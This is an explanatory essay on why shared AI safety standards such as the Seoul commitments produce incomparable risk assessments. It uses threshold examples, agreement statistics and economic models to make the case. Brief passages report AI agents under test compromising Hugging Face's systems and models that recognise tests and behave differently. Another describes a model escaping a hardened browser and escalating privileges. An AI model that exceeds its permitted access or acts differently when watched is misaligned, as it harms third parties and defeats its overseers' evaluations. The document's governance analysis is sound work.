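# How shared AI safety standards diverge under local interpretation

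## Shared AI safety standards and who interprets them

A shared AI safety standard is a rule, principle or commitment that one body writes and many organisations apply. Head offices write them for their subsidiaries; governments and industry groups write them for AI companies; and international organisations write them for their member countries. Those who apply a standard usually have some freedom in how they do it. Two organisations can therefore follow the same text in good faith and produce safety assessments that mean different things.

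In May 2024, sixteen companies that build advanced AI agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds for severe risks that it would consider intolerable unless reduced, and to hold a model back entirely if no measures could keep the risk below those thresholds. The text itself contains no thresholds. A company may define them by what a model can do, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors.

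Each company wrote its own safety standards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 versions, in which a "High" rating has different consequences at different companies. OpenAI required security controls and safeguards for a model it rated "High", Meta would not release one, and Microsoft required further review and mitigations. Elon Musk's company xAI instead tied its thresholds to scores on public tests of dangerous abilities.

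The central standard is the shared text, and a unit is whoever applies it locally, such as a subsidiary, a company, an agency or a country. Local tailoring refers to the choices that the standard leaves to the unit. A government that wants to know which of two models is more dangerous, or a board that wants to know which of its businesses takes more risk, has to compare the units' reports. How much can units vary in how they apply the standard before their assessments stop being comparable?

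### Who writes, who interprets and who checks

The arrangement exists at three levels, and the power to correct a unit's reading weakens from the corporate group to the international agreement.

In a corporate group, head office writes the AI standards and its subsidiaries interpret them. Stanford HAI's *Translating Centralized AI Principles Into Localized Practice* (2026) describes how the luxury group LVMH issued a charter on the responsible use of AI that its 75 subsidiaries put into practice. Under the governance scheme that Stanford researchers developed with LVMH, each subsidiary first checks itself through internal reviews or self-assessments, and reports incidents and deviations. Head office sees the results and, because it owns the subsidiaries, can settle disagreements by instruction.

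The competing companies that sign an industry or government commitment have no common owner, and they interpret the text themselves. Governments announced the Seoul text, while in China an industry alliance coordinated pledges by 17 companies and released them in December 2024. Some of these texts are very general. For example, the principles that King Charles and several AI companies set out on 4 December 2026 are not intended to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

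Companies have done most of the checking of their own models and compliance. The Seoul commitments require a company to explain "how, if at all" outsiders, including governments and academics, help assess its models and its compliance, so a company that involves no outsiders can satisfy the clause by saying so. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported finding no standardised external audits of compliance and no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

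That has begun to change in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) agreed to a voluntary accord, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Each company undertook to build internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Such an auditor can establish that a company's controls do what the company intended. But unless the controls follow a common pattern, companies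 could pass their audits while holding different ideas of what counts as safe.

Governments write international standards together, and each government interprets them at home, as countries do with the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations use its guide on generative AI as non-binding guidance. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed, a day after the companies made their promise in Seoul, to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. The companies did not wait for the nations to develop these thresholds.

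Countries check one another largely through reporting. Nonbinding principles give no country the power to overrule another's interpretation. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process set up the first international framework under which AI developers publicly report how they manage risk. At least 20 developers have done so, but Bengio and colleagues found substantial variation across their reports.

Each level of interpretation builds on the one above it. A company's thresholds under the Seoul commitments should align with the international agreements its home government has joined, and the company should take that government's input "as appropriate". Mistral AI in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates therefore interpret the same sentence with input from different governments. Each company then passes its interpretation to the teams that run the tests. A company's interpretation can also shape the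 next central standard, because lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on companies' own safety documents, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out.

### Fully central and fully local alternatives

In a fully central arrangement, one body would write the rule, test every system against it and give every verdict. Civil aviation comes close in how it sets thresholds. Its regulators set the acceptable level of risk themselves, for example as a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they can do so because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, draws this comparison and explains why the approach is hard to copy for AI. AI has little historical data, its failures may be of kinds nobody has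 seen, and its effects depend on how people and institutions use it. A single assessor also becomes a bottleneck, which is one reason the Stanford researchers steered LVMH away from full centralisation. The advantage of having one assessor use one method is that different verdicts on two systems would normally reflect a difference between the systems.

In a fully local arrangement, there is no common text. The frontier AI companies started out close to this position. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI followed in December 2023. The version history on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page begins on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments were published. Since the Seoul text did not yet exist, the three policies differed because each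 company wrote its own rules, not because any of them had misread a shared standard.

When these companies signed in Seoul, they already had documents that met much of the promise, and the wording accommodated all of these documents. Some of the differences among company thresholds therefore predate the shared standard. The standard gave outsiders a reason to expect comparable assessments, but it did not replace the companies' separate systems for producing them.

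### Models, evaluations, thresholds and safeguards

An AI model is a program that learns its abilities from large amounts of data, so its developers have to test it to discover much of what it can do. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier AI, which they define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones. An unchanged model may therefore meet this definition one year and not the next, as more advanced models appear.

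A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The evaluations that matter most for severe risk look for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and adapt their attacks to the model. This flexibility makes the results less consistent. Bengio and colleagues note that the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model can significantly change the outcome. They also warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, so a test that finds no danger does not show that the danger is low.

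A threshold is a line, drawn in advance, at which a company must do something more. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four kinds by what they measure:

- A compute threshold refers to the computing power that went into training. It is easy to measure, but efficient training can produce a dangerous model with less computing power than expected.
- A risk threshold states how likely a given amount of harm may be. This comes closest to what people care about, but for AI nobody can yet estimate the number well.
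- A capability threshold names an ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen, at which a model may pose unacceptable risk without further protection.
- An outcome-based threshold starts from a harm that must not happen and asks whether the model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to it.

Companies mostly use capability thresholds, as a compromise between thresholds based on computing power and thresholds based on the probability of disaster. A model's capabilities are more closely tied to harm than computing power is, and they are easier to test than the probability of disaster. But a company can learn little from them about the setting in which people will use the model, so it has to make that part of the judgement itself.

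Safeguards are measures that reduce the chance of harm. Some change the model itself, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others are applied outside the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, monitors that interrupt suspicious activity, limits on who gets access, and security against theft of its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

A frontier AI company's safety framework is a document usually built around an "if-then" commitment: if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company will apply certain safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such frameworks. Anthropic's first framework was strict in form. It defined levels of capability, named the protections each level required, and committed the company to pause if it could not put those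 protections in place in time, as GovAI explains. Anthropic substantially rewrote the framework in February 2026.

### One model from test to safeguard

OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 shows the whole sequence. The company's framework has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and, above it, Critical. Earlier models had reached High. A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, without human help, working "zero-day exploits" (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

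On 7 August OpenAI announced that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment, it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold by 18 August, and the company estimated that monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. A separate incident, in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI had compromised the systems of the company Hugging Face, added to the pressure for these measures.

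OpenAI published fuller evidence on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it assembled a new set of 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

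In response to that verdict, OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to talk it into forbidden hacking tasks. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop unauthorised actions, and at first it limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. On 3 September it released Astra as its first model at the Critical level and listed these protections in its *Safety overview* (2026).

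OpenAI said it would involve government agencies and AI safety organisations in testing the model. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, and decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Each step left room for a different answer. The threshold depends on how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. The published benchmark results come from a version of Astra with special access for security work, and a company that tested only the default version might well have recorded lower scores. Another developer could have relied on the older benchmark alone, or discarded it as contaminated and waited for more evidence. All of these choices are consistent with the promise made in Seoul. If one company then reported a model as Critical and another reported its own as below the threshold, readers could not tell from those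 reports whether the models differed or the companies had only judged them differently.

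## What divergence is and when assessments can be compared

A safety rating such as "low" or "high" depends on four choices: which risks count (the scope), how to test for them (the measurement procedure), how bad a result must be before the rating changes (the threshold), and whether reviewers may depart from the test result (the final judgement). The measurement procedure includes the test, its settings, the computing budget, the number of trials and the scoring rule. A central standard may fix any of these or leave them to the local units.

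Units of a single company can differ on several of these choices at once. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) report that marketing, forecasting and customer service teams at LVMH often built AI systems on different assumptions and risk thresholds. Some units measured fairness when they evaluated a model, while others looked only at performance. The researchers relied on interviews, written answers and documents, and had no access to the systems' code or data, so they could not work out how much each choice had changed a rating. An invented example can separate the choices.

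### One system, two ratings

Suppose two businesses in a group, Unit A and Unit B, use the same AI customer service assistant, which can look up accounts and issue refunds. Head office tells both units to rate a system "high" if outsiders could easily misuse it to cause serious harm, and "low" otherwise. Both units test the assistant with scripted attacks. A single attempt to extract another customer's private data succeeds 1% of the time, and a single attempt to obtain a false refund succeeds 2.5% of the time. Each unit bases its rating on the worst result among the risks it counts.

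Unit A counts only privacy, tries each attack once, sets its threshold at 5% and accepts the resulting rating. Its result is 1%, so it reports "low". Unit B counts privacy and refund fraud, tries each attack ten times, and scores an attack as successful if any try works. Its threshold is 3%, and its reviewers raise the rating to "high" if the result is less than one percentage point below that. If the tries are independent and every refund attack has a 2.5% chance of working on each try, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, so Unit B reports "high".

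The table gives Unit A one of Unit B's choices at a time and leaves its other three choices alone.

| What Unit A takes over from Unit B | Result | Threshold | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 5% | Low |
| Scope: refund fraud counts too | 2.5% | 5% | Low |
| Procedure: ten tries per attack | 9.6% | 5% | High |
| Threshold: 3% | 1% | 3% | Low |
| Final judgement: reviewers raise near misses | 1% | 5% | Low |

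Only the change of procedure turns Unit A's rating from "low" to "high". But standardising on single tries would leave the two units' ratings as far apart as before. If Unit B switched to single tries and kept its other choices, its result would be 2.5%, just under its threshold, and its reviewers would still raise the rating to "high". Unit B's scope, threshold and final judgement are together enough to produce the gap. Head office therefore has to try the swaps on both units' assessments before it decides what to standardise.

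### Justified variation, divergence and drift

If Unit A's version of the assistant could not issue refunds, Unit A would be right to leave refund fraud out, and a lower rating would reflect a smaller danger. This is justified variation, in which assessments or safeguards differ because the systems or the circumstances of their use differ. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues want AI governance to leave room for such variation, but point out that existing frameworks rarely address how much variation in interpretation is acceptable.

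Units diverge when their assessments or safeguards differ because of interpretation, not because the systems assessed differ. One way to tell divergence from justified variation is to have each unit rate the other's system as the other uses it. If both units give each system the same rating, the original difference was justified. If Unit B rates both systems higher than Unit A does, the units diverge.

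Drift is divergence over time, when a unit's reading moves away from the central standard or from its own earlier reading. For example, Unit A's reviewers might start passing results slightly above 5% because earlier cases at that level caused no trouble. A new rating after a software update is not drift, because the system has changed. It is also not drift when head office lowers the threshold for everyone and the units follow.

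To detect drift, head office can ask a unit to rate old cases again without seeing its earlier ratings. Some ratings will change even if the unit's standards have not, because people are inconsistent. *Interrater reliability* (McHugh, 2012) cites a study of bone-density X-rays in which the reliability of individual readers' repeated judgements ranged from 0.15 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Unlike this noise, drift moves ratings mostly in one direction. If 12 old cases move from "high" to "low" and only one moves the other way, the unit has probably become more lenient.

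### Different strictness and different meanings

Two units' reports are comparable if a reader can place them on one scale, even if the units use different methods. Accountants have long dealt with this problem, because investors compare companies that keep their own books. The IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting*, which sets out the ideas behind international accounting standards, distinguishes comparability from both uniformity and consistency. Under its definition of comparability, "like things must look alike and different things must look different". Consistency means using the same methods for the same items, which helps to achieve comparability. Allowing several methods for the same item reduces comparability, although disclosure can make up for part of the loss.

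Units' assessments can be compared even when the units differ in strictness. Suppose that Units A and B count the same risks, run the same test and base their ratings on the result, but Unit A's threshold is 5% and Unit B's is 3%. If they publish their results, anyone can apply either threshold to both. If they publish only their ratings and thresholds, a reader can still tell that any system Unit B rates "low" would be "low" at Unit A, and any system Unit A rates "high" would be "high" at Unit B. The reader can't tell how Unit B would rate a system that Unit A rates "low", or how Unit A would rate one that Unit B rates "high", because the result might lie between 3% and 5%, where the units' ratings differ.

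A difference in procedure is harder to correct for. Suppose Unit A publishes its 1% result from single tries, and a reader wants to know what the rate would have been with Unit B's ten tries per attack. If every attack has a 1% chance of working on each try, the rate would be 9.6%. If instead one attack in a hundred always works and the rest never do, it would still be 1%. Unit A's figure is consistent with both, so the reader cannot tell whether the system would exceed a 5% threshold under Unit B's procedure. The two reports cannot be compared until Unit A publishes more detail or repeats the test.

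When two units' assessments differ in scope, their overall ratings can't be compared, but a reader can still compare the risks both units assessed if they report each risk separately. When reviewers override a test result, a reader can undo the change only if the unit also publishes the original result.

Identical wording does not guarantee that assessments can be compared. King, Murray and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that mattered to them (*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, 2004). Everyone chose from the same five answers, ranging from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Mexican respondents reported less say than Chinese respondents, although Mexico's voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had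 happened in China.

The researchers had also asked everyone to rate the same invented people on the same scale. One was a man who could not vote, believed that nobody in government cared about his problem, and suffered in silence. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated themselves as having less say than he did. When King and colleagues compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the invented people, the order of the two countries reversed. There was no independent measure of political influence to check this correction against, and the survey covered only a few provinces in each country. Still, it shows that two groups can interpret the same words so differently that their answers put them in the wrong order.

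Incomparability can also be a matter of degree. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* uses shared descriptions of this kind in nine European countries to measure how much each country's respondents differ from the others in how they use a scale.

AI companies' assessments can be hard to compare because their thresholds can measure different things. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the same model can meet OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking, which concerns what the model can do, without meeting Google DeepMind's, which concerns how much extra harm to expect.

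### Measuring divergence with Cohen's kappa

If two units rate the same cases, the difference between their ratings cannot come from the cases. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases they rate the same, but two units that rate most systems "low" will agree often even if they pay no attention to the systems. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

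Suppose that Units A and B each rate the same 100 systems, without seeing each other's answers.

| | Unit B: high | Unit B: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A: high | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Unit A: low | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 60 = 70 systems, or 70%. To find the agreement expected by chance, imagine that each unit hands out its ratings at random but keeps its own totals. Both would say "high" for 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of the systems and "low" for 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%, which makes 62% in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

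κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.08 / 0.38 ≈ 0.21

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less than that. The units in the example achieved about a fifth of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Researchers disagree on what to call a value of 0.21. It is "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale, which *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes as the usual one. McHugh calls it "minimal", and under a third scheme anything below 0.40 is "poor". The estimate is also imprecise. McHugh's formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.45, so even with 100 systems, head office could not rule out that the units agree no more than they would by chance.

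Unlike kappa alone, the table shows whether different thresholds could fully explain the disagreement. Unit B rates 30 systems "high" and Unit A only 20, so Unit B looks stricter. If the units differed only in their thresholds, Unit B would also rate "high" every system that Unit A does. Both units would then rate 20 systems "high" and 70 "low", and only Unit B would rate the other 10 "high". Agreement would be 90%, chance agreement would still be 62%, and kappa would be about 0.74. In the actual table, Unit A alone rates ten systems "high". A stricter threshold at Unit B cannot explain these ten, so the units must also differ in scope, procedure or judgement, or their measurements must be noisy, and kappa alone does not identify which.

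Most importantly, kappa cannot show which unit is right, because it would be the same if the units swapped all their ratings. Suppose a later investigation proved Unit B right about every system. Unit A would then have caught only 10 of 30 dangerous systems. If the investigation proved Unit A right instead, Unit B would have caught 10 of 20 and raised 20 false alarms. Kappa is 0.21 in both cases. Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the units are right, since they can make the same mistakes or drift in the same direction while still agreeing.

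*Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, 2015) recommends measuring accuracy rather than agreement when the right answers are available. This means measuring how often a rater recognises a truly "high" case, and how often a truly "low" one. Agreement is still worth measuring for AI risk because the right answer is often unknown when the units give their ratings.

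Kappa also depends on how common dangerous systems are. Erdmann and colleagues consider raters who correctly classify 95% of "high" cases and 95% of "low" ones. If half the cases are truly "high", kappa is 0.81. If only 1% are, kappa falls to 0.14, although the raters are equally accurate. This calculation counts against McHugh's treatment of kappa as having the same meaning from one study to the next. A group should not conclude from a higher kappa that its European businesses agree better than its Asian ones, unless both rated similar mixes of systems.

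The choice of test cases matters for the same reason. A set of borderline systems helps show where two units disagree, but its kappa does not describe how well they agree in their everyday work. Erdmann and colleagues therefore insist on a random sample from the population of interest. The raters must also work separately, since *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005) lists non-independent ratings among the factors that affect the size of kappa.

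### Three hard cases

Unit B's 3% threshold may be a deliberate local rule that is stricter than the group's 5%. If the group allows stricter rules, Unit B has not broken the standard, but the ratings still diverge because the same system can be "high" at Unit B and "low" at Unit A. Anterola and colleagues allow stricter local rules in their proposal for common thresholds. A board that saw 30 "high" systems at Unit B and 20 at Unit A might think that Unit B takes more risk, when it may only be more cautious. Unit B can prevent this misreading by also reporting its results against the group's threshold.

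A local law can also force a difference. Suppose the law in Unit B's country requires a person to approve every refund, so Unit B adds this safeguard and Unit A does not. This is justified variation, because it comes from the law and not from Unit B's reading of the group's standard. Unit B might even give the assistant a lower rating for fraud, since a person can now stop a false refund. But if two units in that country disagreed about what counts as approval, they would diverge in their reading of the law.

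Legal labels can cause further confusion. The EU AI Act has its own category of "high-risk" systems, which must meet requirements for documentation and human oversight. If Unit B copied that label into the group's register, its "high" would be a legal category, while Unit A's "high" would be a test result. The register should therefore list legal categories and test results in separate columns.

Leaving a risk out of scope is the hardest of the three to classify. The omission is justified variation if the risk cannot arise, as when an assistant has no power to issue refunds. If the risk can arise and the standard lets units choose which risks to cover, the omission is divergence. If the standard requires every unit to assess that risk, the omission is both divergence and noncompliance. An omission should not be read as a "low" rating in any of these cases. According to Anterola and colleagues,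 Anthropic dropped hacking as a category from its framework in February 2026 but continued to test for it, so readers cannot infer from the missing threshold how well its models can hack.

Missing assessments can also distort kappa. Suppose Unit A never assessed 30 of the 60 systems recorded as "low" by both units, and someone filled in the blanks as "low". Excluding those 30 systems lowers agreement from 70% to 57% and kappa from 0.21 to about 0.09. Units therefore need a separate entry for "not assessed".

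## Why local tailoring is allowed and how divergence grows

A head office could prevent much divergence by writing detailed rules that leave its units no choices. The case against doing so rests on four premises: units know their own circumstances, risks differ from unit to unit, nobody yet knows the best way to assess AI, and the head office can learn from units that try different approaches. Economists and political scientists developed these arguments mainly with governments in mind.

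### Local knowledge and different risks

Local governments usually know more than central governments about what residents want and what services cost. The economist Wallace Oates makes this argument in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (2002) and adds that even a well-informed central government would find it politically hard to give some areas more than others. In the customer service example, Unit B knows how large a refund its assistant can issue and who tries to cheat it, while head office would have to ask.

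A unit can know its customers well and still know little about testing AI. Its manager may not realise that attackers who try ten times succeed far more often than those who try once. If only the unit knows the facts, it can also describe them in whatever way suits it. Local knowledge is therefore a good reason to let units describe their systems and customers, but a weaker reason to let them choose the test and the threshold.

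In 1972 Oates stated the argument from local differences as the decentralisation theorem. If a public service benefits only the people of the area that provides it, and local governments can provide it as cheaply as the central government, then giving each area the level that suits it best is at least as efficient as giving every area the same level.

In a simple example, two units each choose a level of safeguards, *s*. Each level is worth 4 to Unit A and 8 to Unit B, which faces greater risks. The total cost is *s*²/2, so each further level costs more than the last. Unit A does best at level 4 and Unit B at level 8. The best uniform rule is level 6, which is two levels away from each unit's best choice and makes each unit's net benefit 2²/2 = 2 lower than it would be with local tailoring.

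The theorem compares local choice with a uniform level, but a central rule need not be uniform. Head office could require tests for refund fraud wherever an assistant can issue refunds, and no tests elsewhere. If it knew enough to write all such conditions, it could match the result of local choice. Differences in risk therefore support local tailoring only where head office does not know enough to write them into the rule.

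### When harm spills over

The theorem no longer holds when one area's choices affect people elsewhere. Oates himself pointed out that local governments then provide too little because they count only local benefits, according to the research survey *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024).

In the example, suppose that each level of safeguards is also worth *b* to outsiders. The best levels for everyone together are now 4 + *b* and 8 + *b*, but the units still choose 4 and 8. Each choice falls short by *b*, which causes a loss of *b*²/2. A head office that takes outsiders into account would set a uniform level of 6 + *b*, which is still two levels wrong for each unit and causes a loss of 2 for each. Local choice is therefore better when *b* is less than 2, the distance between each unit's own best level and the average, and the uniform rule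 is better when *b* is more than 2. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Besley and Coate with the same pattern, in which local choice is better when spillovers are weak and central provision is better when they are strong.

Governments can deal with spillovers without a uniform rule. The central government can pay part of the cost of local services, so that local governments choose to provide more. In some models, communities pay one another and reach an efficient result without central help, although Agrawal and colleagues regard these models as probable exceptions. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) shows that larger spillovers can weaken the case for central provision if local governments would spend more than the central government, since residents then gain more from their neighbours' spending.

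The size of the spillover from AI depends on the type of harm. A false refund mainly costs the business that pays it. A model that can break into computer networks may harm people who have never dealt with its developer, as happened when AI agents that OpenAI was testing compromised Hugging Face's systems. Local differences are therefore a reasonably strong argument for tailoring the standards for a retailer's chatbots, but a weak one for tailoring those for the severe risks that companies promised in Seoul to control.

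### Unsettled science and learning from differences

If nobody knows which test works best, a central rule may impose a bad one on everyone. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and say there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation. They also warn that early governance choices can shape a technology's path for a long time. Companies might build their laboratories and staff training around an inferior test and then resist replacing it.

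However, local choices can become entrenched in the same way, and a dozen incompatible tests may be harder to replace than one. Uncertainty about the best test is a reason to try several, but units could also run a provisional common test alongside their own and revise it as the science improves. They would have to pay for both.

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of government, experimentalist governance, addresses this kind of uncertainty. As they argue in *Experimentalist governance*, it is meant for problems in which nobody can fix the precise goals and methods in advance and people have to discover them while solving the problem. They consider it especially suitable for international matters, where no sovereign stands above the parties and local conditions vary too much for uniform rules.

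Their main example is the European Union. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, which the *European Law Journal* published in 2008, describe an arrangement with four elements:

- EU institutions and member states jointly set broad goals, such as "good water status", and ways to measure progress.
- National ministries and regulators pursue the goals as they see fit.
- In return for this freedom, they report regularly on the agreed measures, and their peers compare their results with those of countries that use other methods.
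- The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the procedures in light of what they have learned.

Sabel and Zeitlin find this pattern in fields as different as drug authorisation, telecommunications and pensions. Units have much freedom in how they pursue a goal and much less in how they measure success. Suppose Unit A protects its assistant with a filter and Unit B with human approval, and attacks succeed 1% of the time at Unit A and 22% at Unit B. If both units ran the same test on similar systems, head office would learn that the filter probably works better. But if Unit A tried each attack once and Unit B ten times, head office would learn almost nothing about the safeguards.

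The Seoul commitments left companies free to choose both their safeguards and their measures, so experimentalist governance supports only part of their freedom. It also works best when failures are frequent enough to learn from and small enough to survive. Sabel and Zeitlin class the EU's arrangements for food and maritime safety as responses to catastrophe, but with the most dangerous AI systems, a single failed experiment could do harm that outweighs anything learned from it.

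### How vague wording and unequal means cause divergence

Divergence can begin without anyone trying to weaken the standard. Suppose head office tells its units to prevent "serious harm". Unit A's policy manager takes this to mean leaks of private data. An engineer then builds a test from attacks that the unit's existing software can run, and a second manager picks a threshold that seems reasonable for last year's assistant. The next team copies the test because it already has a budget and a reporting template. Unit B starts from the same two words but makes different choices at each step. After a year, each unit has its own settled procedure, which its staff regard as the meaning of the standard.

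A more precise text would remove some of these choices, but drafters often need vague words to agree on a shared standard. The Seoul text, for instance, was loose enough to fit the different frameworks companies already had.

Units also differ in their resources. Trying each attack ten times takes about ten times as much computing as trying it once, and good red-teaming requires scarce experts. Monitoring AI agents is also expensive, as OpenAI found with Astra, and a smaller developer might avoid the expense by deciding that "monitoring" means checking a sample.

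Governments have the same difficulty. *Governing AI in Federal Systems* (Whittington, Thomas and Clinch, 2026) reports on a May 2026 workshop in Washington, where 17 experts on federal countries discussed AI policy. They said that national governments often write AI strategies that states and local authorities lack the capacity to carry out. In Brazil, the state of Goiás has passed its own AI laws and set up formal AI education programmes, while some other states have barely begun. The participants also noted that some states reject a national strategy because they disagree with it, so a gap in practice does not prove that a state lacks money or skill. These are experts' impressions, not measurements, so they cannot show how much each cause contributes.

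### When competition weakens or strengthens safeguards

A company with the money and expertise for a cautious reading of the standard may still choose a lenient one, because caution delays its products. According to the race-to-the-bottom argument, rivals then have to become lenient too or lose business. Whether this happens depends largely on who pays for the harm that lenient readings cause.

Suppose Companies A and B apply the same standard, which each can read as requiring either full or light safeguards. If both choose the same safeguards, each earns $50 million. If only one chooses light safeguards, it releases its model sooner and earns $70 million, while its rival earns $30 million. Full safeguards cost $10 million and light ones cost nothing. A company with light safeguards causes $60 million of harm on average. It bears $15 million of this through lawsuits and repairs, and outsiders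 bear the rest. The table shows what each company has left after these costs, in millions of dollars.

| | Company B: full | Company B: light |
|---|---|---|
| Company A: full | A 40, B 40 | A 20, B 55 |
| Company A: light | A 55, B 20 | A 35, B 35 |

Company A is $15 million better off with light safeguards, whatever Company B does. The same is true of Company B, so both choose light safeguards and end up with $35 million each, although they would have had $40 million each with full safeguards. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies would benefit from a rule that required them to use full safeguards.

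Stricter liability can reverse the result. Light safeguards bring a company $20 million in extra revenue and save it $10 million, so they are profitable only if it bears less than $30 million of the harm. Suppose courts made each company bear $40 million. If its rival used full safeguards, a company would earn $30 million with light safeguards and $40 million with full ones. If its rival used light safeguards, it would earn $10 million with light safeguards and $20 million with full ones. Both would therefore choose full safeguards. If each company bore less than $10 million, both would earn more when both used light safeguards than when both used full ones. Only outsiders would lose, so the companies would have no financial reason to want a common rule.

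Reputation can have the same effect as liability. Suppose customers prefer the safer product, so a company with light safeguards earns $35 million while a careful rival earns $65 million. Each company then does better with full safeguards, even if it pays for none of the harm. But customers can reward the more careful company only if they can tell which one it is, so this pressure largely disappears if the companies' safety reports are not comparable.

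Lawsuits and reputation have limits as remedies when the possible harm is very large. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it fully account for the risk of a catastrophe. And if disasters are rare, a company with light safeguards may keep a reputation for safety for years.

Competition can also lead companies to interpret the same standard differently. If Company A would bear $40 million of the harm it caused and Company B only $15 million, perhaps because Company B operates where courts are more lenient, Company A chooses full safeguards and Company B chooses light ones, even though both have the same text and evidence. Some safety frameworks let a rival's choice affect the interpretation directly through a marginal-risk clause, under which a company assesses its model's risk relative to what other available models already make possible.

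The best evidence on races to the bottom comes from governments that compete for business. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration gave American states some responsibility for the environment, and they could have attracted factories by tolerating more pollution. Oates reports that the few studies of this period all found no decline in environmental quality or in spending on pollution control, and that there were even some signs of a race to the top. In theory, too, competition between governments can lead to efficient or inadequate services, depending on the model's assumptions.

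These findings count against the view that competition always lowers standards. They are less reassuring about frontier AI, because a state's voters breathe much of the pollution from its factories, while an AI company's owners may bear only a small part of the harm its models could cause. American states may have been above the example's $30 million line, while AI companies may be below it.

### Decoupling

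A company under commercial pressure can keep its safety policy while letting daily work depart from it. Sociologists call this decoupling, following Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which sought to explain why so many organisations have elaborate formal structures that do little to control what their staff do.

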